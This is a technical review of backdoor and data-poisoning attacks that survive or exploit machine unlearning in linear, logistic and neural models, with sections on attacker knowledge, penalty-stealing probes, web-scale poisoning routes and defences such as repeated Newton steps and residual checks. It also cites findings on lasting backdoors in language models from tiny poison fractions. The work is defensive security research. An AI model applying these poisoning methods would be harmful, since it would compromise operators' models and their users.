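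They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker who had contributed 10% of the training data deleted 2% to 3% of the full dataset. The attack success rate was 72.3% with Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update and 64.7% with their second-order update. When the attacker had contributed half of the data, the rates were 92.3% and 80.9%. With random deletions and a random trigger, the rate was about 2%.

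Unlike the attacks that use camouflage, this one probably depends on inaccurate updates. With the first-order update, deleting 2.1% of the data lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 87.1%. Retraining on the remaining data would normally lower accuracy far less. The comparison with random deletions leaves the cause unclear because the trigger was random too, and an optimised trigger might partly fool the original network before any deletion. Retraining a linear or logistic model without a small share of ordinary points usually changes the weights very little, so the attack looks much less promising for those models.

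Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker plants a weak backdoor and then strengthens it through deletions. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 37.4% of the time before deletion. After the first-order update, it worked 58.4% of the time if the attacker had contributed 10% of the data, and 86.3% if the attacker had contributed half. In the second case, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.4%, which an operator would probably notice. With SISA and 3% of the data poisoned, the attacker's chosen deletions still worked better than random ones, so this version does not depend entirely on an inaccurate update.

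### Variants from 2025

Later attacks on neural networks change who requests the deletion, what the request contains or what it achieves. *BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moves the camouflage attack to federated learning. One malicious client trains on backdoor and camouflage samples, so its contributions look normal, and then asks the server to unlearn the camouflage. The attack applies to full retraining and approximate unlearning.

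In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), the attacker spreads a weak malicious signal across several classes during training, then amplifies it by requesting the deletion of only unpoisoned samples. The request would look innocent to an operator who inspected the forget set, because it contains no altered data.

In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2025), the attacker plants several groups of points that pull the model's parameters in different directions. Deleting a group removes its pull, so the attacker can choose a target after training and steer the model toward it by deleting the right groups.

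Deletion can also disable a backdoor. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, the attacker uses a working backdoor and then requests the deletion of only some of the poisons, since a large request might look suspicious. The attacker uses a substitute model to design a trigger that works after training but fails after this partial deletion. This would be difficult in ridge regression with exact removal and a weak penalty, because the attacker would usually have to delete nearly all the poisons.

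## How much must the attacker know?

The attacker needs to know very little if the operator uses the influence update. A strong trigger on a feature that is blank in the clean data survives this update even if the attacker doesn't know the formula. The attacker needs to know much more to leave a backdoor after the Newton removal step in logistic regression, including a good idea of how the model scores clean images. The most direct experiment on attacker knowledge tested an attack meant to slow removal down rather than preserve a backdoor. In that experiment, substitute data worked almost as well as the real training data.

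Studies of poisoning usually compare a white-box attacker, who sees the training data and the model, with a grey-box attacker, who sees only part of this. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a standard grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but must collect similar data to use in place of the training set. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) argues that many attacks depend on unrealistic assumptions, and it separates knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training data so that researchers can weaken each separately.

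An attack on unlearning also depends on the removal formula, the Hessian, the ridge penalty, any secret noise, and the contents and timing of the forget set. Figures below with no named source come from the update formulas, not from experiments.

### The formula and its Hessian

In the earlier ridge regression example with nine poisons, the influence update left most of the trigger weight in place, while the Newton step removed all of it. The attacker would plant the same poisons in either case, so an attacker who doesn't know which formula will be used only lacks a way to tell whether the attack will work.

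In logistic regression, a wrong guess about which update the operator uses can make the attack backfire. In the earlier example where ten clean points also contained the trigger, the backdoor survived the influence update, but the Newton step made the attacker's label less likely than retraining did. The attacker might not be able to tell from the operator's documentation which update is in use, because papers use the name "influence function" for both.

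### The ridge penalty

For a blank trigger in ridge regression, the backdoor's survival depends on the ratio of the poisons' curvature to the penalty. Suppose the attacker guesses the penalty and plants just enough poisons for the trigger to move the prediction halfway to the target label after the influence update. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess.

| Actual penalty | Gap closed before removal | Gap closed after the influence update |
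|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the guess | 96% | 92% |
| Half the guess | 83% | 69% |
| As guessed | 71% | 50% |
| Twice the guess | 55% | 30% |
| Ten times the guess | 19% | 4% |

An attacker who is unsure of the penalty can plan for the largest plausible one. Planning for a penalty ten times larger means adding ten times as many poisons, which requires more resources and makes them easier to notice. If the operator scales the penalty by the number of training points, the attacker must also know roughly how many there are. For example, a penalty of 0.001 per training point amounts to 10 with 10,000 points and 1,000 with a million.

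The penalty is also hard to keep secret. At the trained weights, the penalty's gradient cancels the gradient of the data loss, so anyone who has the weights and the training data can solve for $\lambda$. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) reports attacks that accurately recover such settings. The attacks apply to ridge and logistic regression, and the paper tests them on Amazon's machine learning service.

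An attacker without the training data could use a probe. Suppose the attacker plants one point that contains only a white three-by-three patch, labelled 1, in the training data of a ridge regression. After training, the attacker submits the same image and gets a score $s$. If the patch is blank in all other data, the unscaled penalty is

$$\lambda=\frac{9(1-s)}{s},$$

so a score of 0.9 means a penalty of 1. This works only if the service returns raw scores and later retrains with the same penalty, giving the attacker a second chance to plant data.

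Knowing the penalty matters more when the attacker optimises the shape of the poisons as well as their number. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested this with poisons meant to lower accuracy. The researchers designed the poisons against a substitute model, then added them to the training data of a different model, the target. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, trained on 500 images of eights and nines. Poisons generally worked best when the substitute's penalty was about as strong as the target's. The exception was poisons designed on strongly penalised logistic and ridge substitutes, which seemed to transfer better to linear models in general. In some cases, poisons designed on a substitute did more damage than poisons designed on the target itself, probably because the optimisation found a better solution on the smoother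 model.

### The feature extractor and the type of model

When a neural network supplies the features for a logistic regression, a backdoor's survival depends on the size of the trigger in those features, not in the original image. An attacker can download a public network and measure this size, but has to guess it for a private network. Errors in the guess have a large effect because curvature grows with the square of the trigger's size. If the network responds to the trigger only a fifth as strongly as expected, a backdoor that should have closed 81% of the gap after the influence update closes only 7%.

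The network may also map the trigger onto features that clean images use. In ridge regression, the clean data's curvature in that direction then acts like an extra penalty. If the curvature is 9 from the nine poisons, 1 from the penalty and 90 from the clean data, the influence update leaves only 9% of what the poisons added.

In experiments, these mistakes also weaken other kinds of poisoning attack. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), poisons can still work, though less well, when the attacker knows little about the features, and designing them against several networks at once helps. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that poisons designed against logistic regression did much less damage to other types of model.

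### The rest of the training data

The attacker needs to know only two things to beat the influence update with a blank trigger: that the trigger's features are blank, and roughly how the model scores the poisons' other features. The first is easy to learn for handwritten digits, since a few examples show that the corners are usually empty.

The attacker must know more for the poisons to survive the Newton removal step. The next table returns to the earlier logistic example, with 100 clean images that naturally contain the trigger and 110 similar poisons. It varies the score that these images get from their other features. The last column is for a new image that contains the trigger and gets a score of −2 from its other features.

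| Score of the clean images without the trigger | Trigger weight after the Newton step | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 3.85 | 0.86 |
| −5 | 2.88 | 0.71 |
| −4 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| −3 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The Newton step lowers the trigger weight by about 2.1 in every row, so the backdoor survives only if training pushed the weight high enough. How high it goes depends on how confidently the model classifies the clean images, which depends on the penalty and the rest of the data. The number of clean images with the trigger matters less. The same 110 poisons leave the attacker's label with a probability of 0.63 if there are 50 such images instead of 100, and 0.68 if there are 200.

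### The secret noise

The noise in certified removal is drawn at random, so an attacker cannot know it before planting data, but this hardly matters. In a ridge regression with a total penalty of 10 and 90 poisons with a trigger of size 1, the influence update leaves a trigger weight of 0.81, and noise with $\sigma=1$ typically shifts that weight by about 0.02. Marchant and colleagues hid the noise even from their white-box attacker, who designed the poisons against a noise-free model, and the attack still worked.

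### The forget set and its timing

The calculations so far assume the operator removes all the poisons at once. Removing them one at a time with the same formula gives a different result. The table uses the nine-poison ridge example, where the trigger weight starts at 0.90.

| How the operator removes the nine poisons | Trigger weight afterwards |
|---|---|
| One influence update for all nine | 0.81 |
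| One at a time, reusing the original Hessian | 0.76 |
| One at a time, recomputing the Hessian before each removal | 0.45 |
| Newton removal step, in one batch or one at a time | 0 |

In the third row, the Hessian used for each removal includes the point being removed but not those already removed. The share of the trigger weight that survives is $a^2/(a^2+\lambda)$, where $a$ is the size of the trigger. This share doesn't depend on the number of poisons, so extra copies no longer help the attacker, but a larger trigger does. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, a full-brightness three-by-three patch keeps 90% of its weight. An attacker who doesn't know how the operator will process the deletions is better off enlarging the trigger than adding copies.

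Delay can also weaken the attack. If the operator scales the penalty by the number of points and the dataset grows tenfold before the removal, a total penalty of 10 becomes 100. Once the model is retrained on the larger dataset, the 90 poisons from the noise example would close 22% of the gap after an influence update, instead of 81%.

An incomplete forget set, by contrast, helps the attacker.

### Substitute data compared with the real data

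Marchant and colleagues tested their slow-down attack in the only direct comparison of white-box and grey-box attackers against an influence-based removal method. The white-box attacker designed the poisons using the real training data, while the grey-box attacker knew the type of model but used the datasets' separate test images. The table shows the retrain interval, which is shorter when the attack is stronger.

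| Dataset | No attack | Real training data | Substitute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits (MNIST) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Threes and eights (Binary-MNIST) | 132 | 8.15 | 7.88 |

On the ten digits, the grey-box attack achieved 99% of the white-box attack's reduction. In the longer test of 500 deletion requests, it triggered retraining slightly more often than the white-box attack on both datasets, at 4.63% against 4.43% of requests on the ten digits and 7.90% against 7.69% on the threes and eights. These results don't show that knowing less helps, because the white-box attacker replaced existing training images while the grey-box attacker added new ones.

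Substitute data should work well here for three reasons. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best solution, and two large samples from the same source give similar solutions. The penalty was scaled by the number of points, so a smaller substitute dataset did not change its relative strength. The exact direction of the removal step also doesn't matter to the attack, because any long step uses up the budget.

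A backdoor must leave a particular error in the trigger's direction that is large enough to change predictions. The algebra suggests that, for a blank trigger and the influence update, this takes even less knowledge than the slow-down attack. For the Newton step, the table of clean-image scores shows that a moderate mistake can ruin the attack. Marchant and colleagues did not test an attacker with the wrong penalty or one whose substitute data came from a different source. Test images from the same collection are about the best substitute an attacker could hope for.

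### Attacks built on substitute models

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to design poisons. The attacker has full access to a substitute model and a representative sample of the training data. The attacker finds the 100 training images with the most useful influence on a target prediction, then uses the derivative of the influence formula to make small changes to their pixels.

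They tested it on a small image classifier trained on 45,000 photographs, using each of the ten classes in turn as the target for each of 200 test images. After one more round of training on the altered images, the probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 runs. The target class was the model's top prediction in 37% of runs, up from 10%. The starting figure has to be 10%, because exactly one of the ten targets for each image is the class the model already predicts.

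The attack was much less reliable when the substitute and target had different architectures, and Rosser and colleagues call this transfer "weak and asymmetric". The probability of the target class often rose by 0.2 to 0.5, but these figures are for the best of three test images for each pair of classes, so a typical attempt would do worse. The effect also shrank with longer retraining, and in a small language model the altered data changed the top prediction at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a later paper on influential training examples, also describes *Infusion*'s reliable effects as limited to images.

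An older result that Rosser and colleagues mention is more relevant to linear models. Koh and Liang flipped 77% of the test predictions in a dog-versus-fish classification task by changing two training images. They kept the feature network fixed and retrained only the last layer, so their attacker knew the features exactly and could compute influence accurately. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from how well the attacker's formula describes the target, although the tasks also differ.

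Neither attack included a removal step. Huang and colleagues' camouflage attack did. Their attacker starts with a substitute model trained on public data from a different source, then adjusts it using a small dataset similar to the operator's. The backdoor still worked almost 100% of the time after exact unlearning. But activating a backdoor whose poisons are still in the data is easier than preserving one after its poisons have been removed.

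### Does secrecy protect the operator?

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the method. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) gives the standard reason, that defences relying on the attacker's ignorance have proved ineffective in cybersecurity. The formulas for influence-based removal are published, and Marchant and colleagues have released the code for their attack. Only a few updates are plausible, so an attacker can try all of them on a substitute model.

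A white-box attacker is often unrealistic, and the operator has choices that an attacker can't learn from published papers. The operator might retrain without warning, change the penalty or remove the points in an unexpected order. These choices matter more than hiding the formula because they can change the outcome after the attacker has committed to a set of poisons. Retraining removes the backdoor completely, but changing the penalty only raises the number of poisons the attacker needs.

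Uncertainty is also a limited deterrent. If the operator retrains after half of all removals, an attacker who can try again with new accounts still succeeds about half the time, and as Rosser and colleagues observe, an attacker needs only one combination that works. Secrecy does very little against a bright patch in an empty corner, but it does protect against attacks that need precise tuning, such as those on the Newton step.

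### Who can add data and request its deletion?

An attacker who knows everything still has to get poisons into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to do this when the data come from the web. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the list is published. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve poisoned content to anyone who downloads the dataset later. The other method targets sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverses it on the site.

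Later research has lowered estimates of how much data an attacker must control, at least for language models. Rosser and colleagues cite Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) for the finding that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data can create a lasting backdoor. They also cite Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisons needed stays nearly constant. The algebra for a linear model shows that the number of poisons a blank trigger needs is also independent of the amount of clean data if the penalty is unscaled, but grows in proportion to the dataset if the penalty is scaled.

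An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive a clean-up doesn't need to be able to request deletions, because the operator starts the removal, but the slow-down and camouflage attacks do require it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, treat contributing data and requesting deletion as separate roles but note that one person commonly has both, because privacy law lets people withdraw their own data. Fake accounts would give an attacker both roles many times over, whereas someone who poisons a scraped web page may have no account from which to make a request. Checking that the points in a request were in the training data stops some attacks, but not slow-down or camouflage, because the attacker's points were in that data.

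### A method that assumes no crafted data

Some new removal methods exclude this kind of attacker by assumption. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for removing several similar points. The operator makes an influence-style update for the first point, then repeats that step for each similar point, scaled according to how strongly its features correlate with the first point's. In the paper's test on house prices, this was 82 times as fast as a standard influence update.

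They present the method as a way to remove poisoned data from systems such as spam filters, and they consider an attacker who can see the model and request deletions. Yet they assume that the trained weights are trustworthy and that nobody has crafted feature vectors to produce a high correlation. Training on any poison violates the first assumption, and training on identical copies of a poison also violates the second.

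In the nine-poison ridge example, the shortcut would leave a trigger weight of about 0.7, where retraining leaves zero. It also fails in the earlier camouflage example, where nine poisons are cancelled out by nine otherwise identical points with the opposite label. If the operator deletes one point of each kind, the correct trigger weight is still zero. But the shortcut compares features and not labels, so it repeats the first step instead of reversing it, and the weight ends at about −0.16.

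Thakur and colleagues leave tests against attackers to future work. They recommend the method for production systems but report results only on research datasets, so their paper does not show whether any operator removes data this way.

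## Which changes to the procedure stop a backdoor from surviving?

If the operator knows all the poisons, one change is enough for each model. For linear regression, the operator should compute the removal step with the Hessian of the retained data. For logistic regression, the operator should repeat that step until the gradient on the retained data is almost zero. The updated model then matches the retrained one, so the removed points no longer affect it. Neither change helps when poisons remain in the data.

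| Repair | Trigger blank in all retained data | Trigger shared with clean points | Poisons nobody found | Backdoor released by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Newton removal step | Removes it | Removes it in linear regression, but not always in logistic regression | No help | No help |
| Newton steps until the residual is near zero | Removes it | Removes it | No help | No help |
| Retraining | Removes it | Removes it | No help | No help |

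### The right Hessian for linear regression

Computing the Hessian on the retained data turns the influence update into the Newton removal step. This step is exact for linear regression, so an attacker can't help a backdoor survive by using identical copies, bright patches or oversized points. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the method requires a new inverse Hessian for each forget set.

The shortcut for updating a stored inverse can lose precision because it divides by one minus the leverage, which is tiny when the poisons supply nearly all the curvature in some direction. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and if the poisons' curvature is a trillion times the penalty's, the subtraction leaves only about four of them accurate. Recomputing the Hessian from the retained data avoids this problem.

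An operator who must keep the old inverse can still reach the right answer by repeating the update, recomputing the gradient on the retained data each time. In the ridge example with nine poisons, each pass leaves 90% of the trigger weight, so reducing it to 1% of its original size takes 44 passes.

### Repeating the step for logistic regression

In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the operator recomputes both the gradient and the Hessian after each step:

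$$w_{t+1}=w_t-H_R(w_t)^{-1}\,\nabla L_R(w_t).$$

The first Newton step can use the removed points' gradients, but later steps need the retained data. The table continues the two earlier logistic examples. One step overshoots in the first example, where ten clean points contain the trigger, and falls short in the second, where 100 clean images contain it.

| Newton steps | Trigger weight, first example | Gradient residual | Trigger weight, second example | Gradient residual |
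|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 10.8 | 5.00 | 55.0 |
| 1 | −3.26 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 13.6 |
| 2 | −1.13 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 4.82 |
| 3 | −1.59 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| 4 | −1.63 | 0.0008 | −0.29 | 0.21 |
| 5 | −1.63 | below 0.0001 | −0.43 | 0.004 |
| Retraining | −1.63 | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |

In the second example, the attacker's label had a probability of 0.71 on a new triggered image after one step. A second step lowered it to 0.40, and the fifth lowered it to 0.08, the same probability as after retraining.

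Running the optimizer to convergence gives the retrained model because a loss with a ridge penalty has only one point where the gradient is zero. The poisoned starting weights affect how many steps the operator needs, but not where they end. For gradient descent, *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that the computation needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance from the starting weights to the retrained model. However, it is also proportional to the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A blank trigger lies in the direction of smallest curvature, so gradient descent removes it slowly. Newton's method corrects for the difference in curvature.

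### When Newton steps overshoot

Newton's method can also fail to converge. Suppose the trigger is the only feature, it appears in ten clean points of each class, and the penalty is $\tfrac12w^2$. The retrained weight is zero by symmetry. If 300 poisons have pushed the weight to 3.15, successive Newton steps on the retained data give −3.74, 5.41, −8.66 and 9.93, and then alternate between about −10 and 10. At large weights, the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the data add almost no curvature and the quadratic approximation puts the minimum far past the true one.

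The usual remedy is a backtracking line search. The operator tries the full step, checks the loss on the retained data, and halves the step until the loss falls enough. In this example, the first full step would raise the loss from 37.3 to 44.9. Half that step lowers the loss to 14.1 and brings the weight to −0.30, and the next full step brings the weight to 0.004. In the first example in the table, every full step lowers the loss, so a line search would accept them all.

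*Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) proves, for a similar strongly convex problem, that Newton's method with a line search reaches the minimum from any starting point. Shortening every step by the same factor is less reliable. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) gives the example of the convex loss $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, where each full Newton step turns $x$ into $-x^3$. Even with every step halved, the method diverges from starting points beyond about 2.24. A ridge penalty prevents this divergence if the fixed factor is small enough, but the short steps are then needlessly slow near the minimum.

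Searching for the step length adds little computation. Shea and Schmidt (2024), in *Greedy Newton*, note that for logistic regression with $n$ points and $d$ features, forming the Hessian takes $O(nd^2)$ time, while evaluating the loss takes only $O(nd)$. They recommend searching for the best step length, which can be longer than the full step. In their experiments, which started from zero weights, backtracking always accepted the full step. Overshooting may therefore be rare in ordinary fitting, but this may not hold for removal, which starts from weights that an attacker has influenced.

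### When to stop

The operator can also use the earlier limit on how much of a backdoor survives a given residual to decide when to stop. With a total penalty of 10 and triggers of length 3 or less, once the residual is below 0.33, the surviving backdoor can change the score by at most 0.1.

Shang and colleagues also use the size of the residual to decide when to stop. If it is still too large after a set number of Newton steps, their method switches to gradient descent with a line search. They tested it on simulated logistic regressions that had no poisons and whose features varied by very different amounts. With a limit of three Newton steps, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed the fallback. Using only gradient descent took about 125 times as many arithmetic operations. The second example above needs five steps to come close to the retrained model, which is a good reason to rely on the residual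 instead of a fixed number of steps.

Repeated Newton steps also weaken the slow-down attack. When a deletion exceeds the removal budget, the operator can take more steps with the same secret noise until the measured residual is small, instead of training from scratch. The attack then adds a few steps to each request. However, reusing the noise does not solve the earlier problem with adaptive requests.

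### Checks after an update

Measuring the residual takes one pass over the retained data. The measurement must include the penalty and, for a certified model, the noise term. It detects every update failure described so far, including those that the certificate's upper bound misses when the operator uses the wrong Hessian.

The operator can also check features that are zero in all the retained data. Retraining would set their weights to exactly zero, so the operator can replace any other value with zero. With certified removal, the correct value is instead minus the feature's noise term divided by the total penalty. An attacker can avoid this check by placing the trigger where a few clean images have faint marks.

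If the poisons share a visible pattern, the operator can add that pattern to clean inputs and measure how often the model gives the answer the attacker wants. This tests the backdoor directly, but only for triggers the operator knows or can guess.

The operator can also measure the joint leverage of the forget set, which is the largest share of the curvature that the group supplies in any one direction. For $k$ points, this is the largest eigenvalue of a $k\times k$ matrix with entries

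$$\sqrt{\varphi_i\varphi_j}\;x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j .$$

For the nine identical poisons, every entry is 0.1 and the joint leverage is 0.9. When the trigger is blank in the retained data, the joint leverage also equals the share of the trigger weight that would remain after an influence update, in both linear and logistic regression.

Searching for unknown groups this way is much harder. There are about $3\times10^{30}$ ways to choose nine points from 10,000, so the operator has to start with likely candidates, such as points that share a rare feature and a label. Many of these will be clean, because an unusual word in a few emails produces the same pattern. Marchant and colleagues similarly object to filtering out highly influential points, because some clean points are naturally influential. A group can also be harmful without standing out. In the second logistic example, the 110 poisons have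 a joint leverage of only 51%, because the clean images share the trigger.

### Limiting the attacker before training

Limits on feature size make a backdoor harder to plant, as the earlier example of rescaled images showed. Standardisation, a common step that divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, can undo this protection. If only nine of 10,000 points use a feature, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it raises the total curvature on that feature from 9 to nearly 10,000. Faint triggers then count as much as bright ones. Fixed limits, or scales measured on trusted data, avoid this.

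A stronger ridge penalty also helps, but in the slow-down experiments the strongest one lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Operators tend to choose weak penalties for accuracy, and these are also the hardest to combine with certification. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* found that methods that add enough noise to cover any possible dataset stay accurate under strong penalties but lose accuracy under weak ones.

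Adding noise cannot make up for a bad update. In the earlier example with 90 poisons and a total penalty of 10, the influence update leaves a trigger weight of 0.81, which gives a residual of 8.1. Hiding that residual at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 36. That noise would typically shift the trigger weight by 3.6, more than four times the weight left by the update.

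Other methods give guarantees against a limited number of poisons without identifying them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for each weight during training. The ranges contain every value that training could have produced if an attacker had changed up to a chosen number of points. If every model within the ranges gives the correct answer for an input, no such attack could have caused an error on that input.

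Narrower ranges certify more predictions but take longer to compute. In a test with 128 points and one possible flipped label, a fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15. The exact calculation handles squared loss but not logistic loss.

The guarantees are weakest against backdoors. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that classified retinal scans. Even with no poisoned data, letting an attacker change each input by 0.009 when the model was used lowered the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%. By comparison, a white patch on a black background changes pixels by 1. Adjusting the limit on gradients to improve the guarantees also made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

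An older method splits the data among many voting models, as SISA does, so each poisoned example affects only one vote. On digit data with flipped labels, it gave stronger guarantees than *Abstract Gradient Training* in every setting compared. But it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while *Abstract Gradient Training* took seconds.

### Why not simply retrain?

For most linear and logistic models, retraining is the best response to a known attack. It needs no removal formula, and its errors depend only on how well the optimiser converged. Guo and colleagues trained on a million photographs in 124 seconds. At that speed, one machine could retrain almost 700 times a day, and each run can remove any number of points.

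Fast influence updates are most useful for routine privacy requests, which are frequent. Attacks are discovered rarely enough that an operator can retrain the model whenever someone suspects poisoning. Scheduled retraining is still worthwhile, because an attacker could submit a privacy request to delete their own poisons. The deletion would remove the evidence from the dataset, but the influence update would leave most of the backdoor in the model.

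Retraining is harder to justify when there are billions of records or many models to maintain. Starting from the current weights reduces the computation needed. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) argues that, for its noisy form of gradient descent, this saves the most computation on large datasets, where deleting a few points changes the model little. Repeated Newton steps also retrain the model from a good starting point, so the choice between these methods is mainly a choice of optimiser.

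Losing the training data is a more serious obstacle to retraining. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) identifies the need to store the full dataset as retraining's main drawback, and an operator may have promised to delete the records after training. In linear regression, the operator can compute the new weights exactly without those records by keeping only the sums $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, subtracting the removed points' contributions and solving again.

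Logistic regression has no such summary. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) notes that certified methods often use stored statistics such as the full-data Hessian. With the stored Hessian and the removed points, an operator can take one Newton step, which is enough to remove a backdoor with a blank trigger. Further steps and the residual check need the retained data. An operator who has discarded all the records cannot even search them for poisons.

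### Poisons that are still in the data

None of these repairs to the update removes a backdoor if its poisons are still in the retained data, either because the operator missed them or because an attacker requested deletion of only the camouflage points.

Going beyond exact removal can help when some poisons have been missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, selective synaptic dampening removed the effect of BadNets-style patches from neural networks with only 10% of the manipulated data identified, but it significantly lowered overall accuracy. It also failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. Finding the remaining poisons and retraining avoids this loss of accuracy. The search method in *Delta-Influence* outperformed five other detection methods in the paper's tests.

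A released backdoor is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. In the neural network tests in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, deleting random clean points lowered that accuracy about as much as deleting the camouflage did. The joint leverage of the deletion request is more informative. In the ridge example with nine poisons and nine camouflage points, the camouflage has a joint leverage of 47%, while nine typical points in a large dataset would have almost none. An operator who sees such high leverage can look for other training points with the same unusual feature before deploying the updated model.
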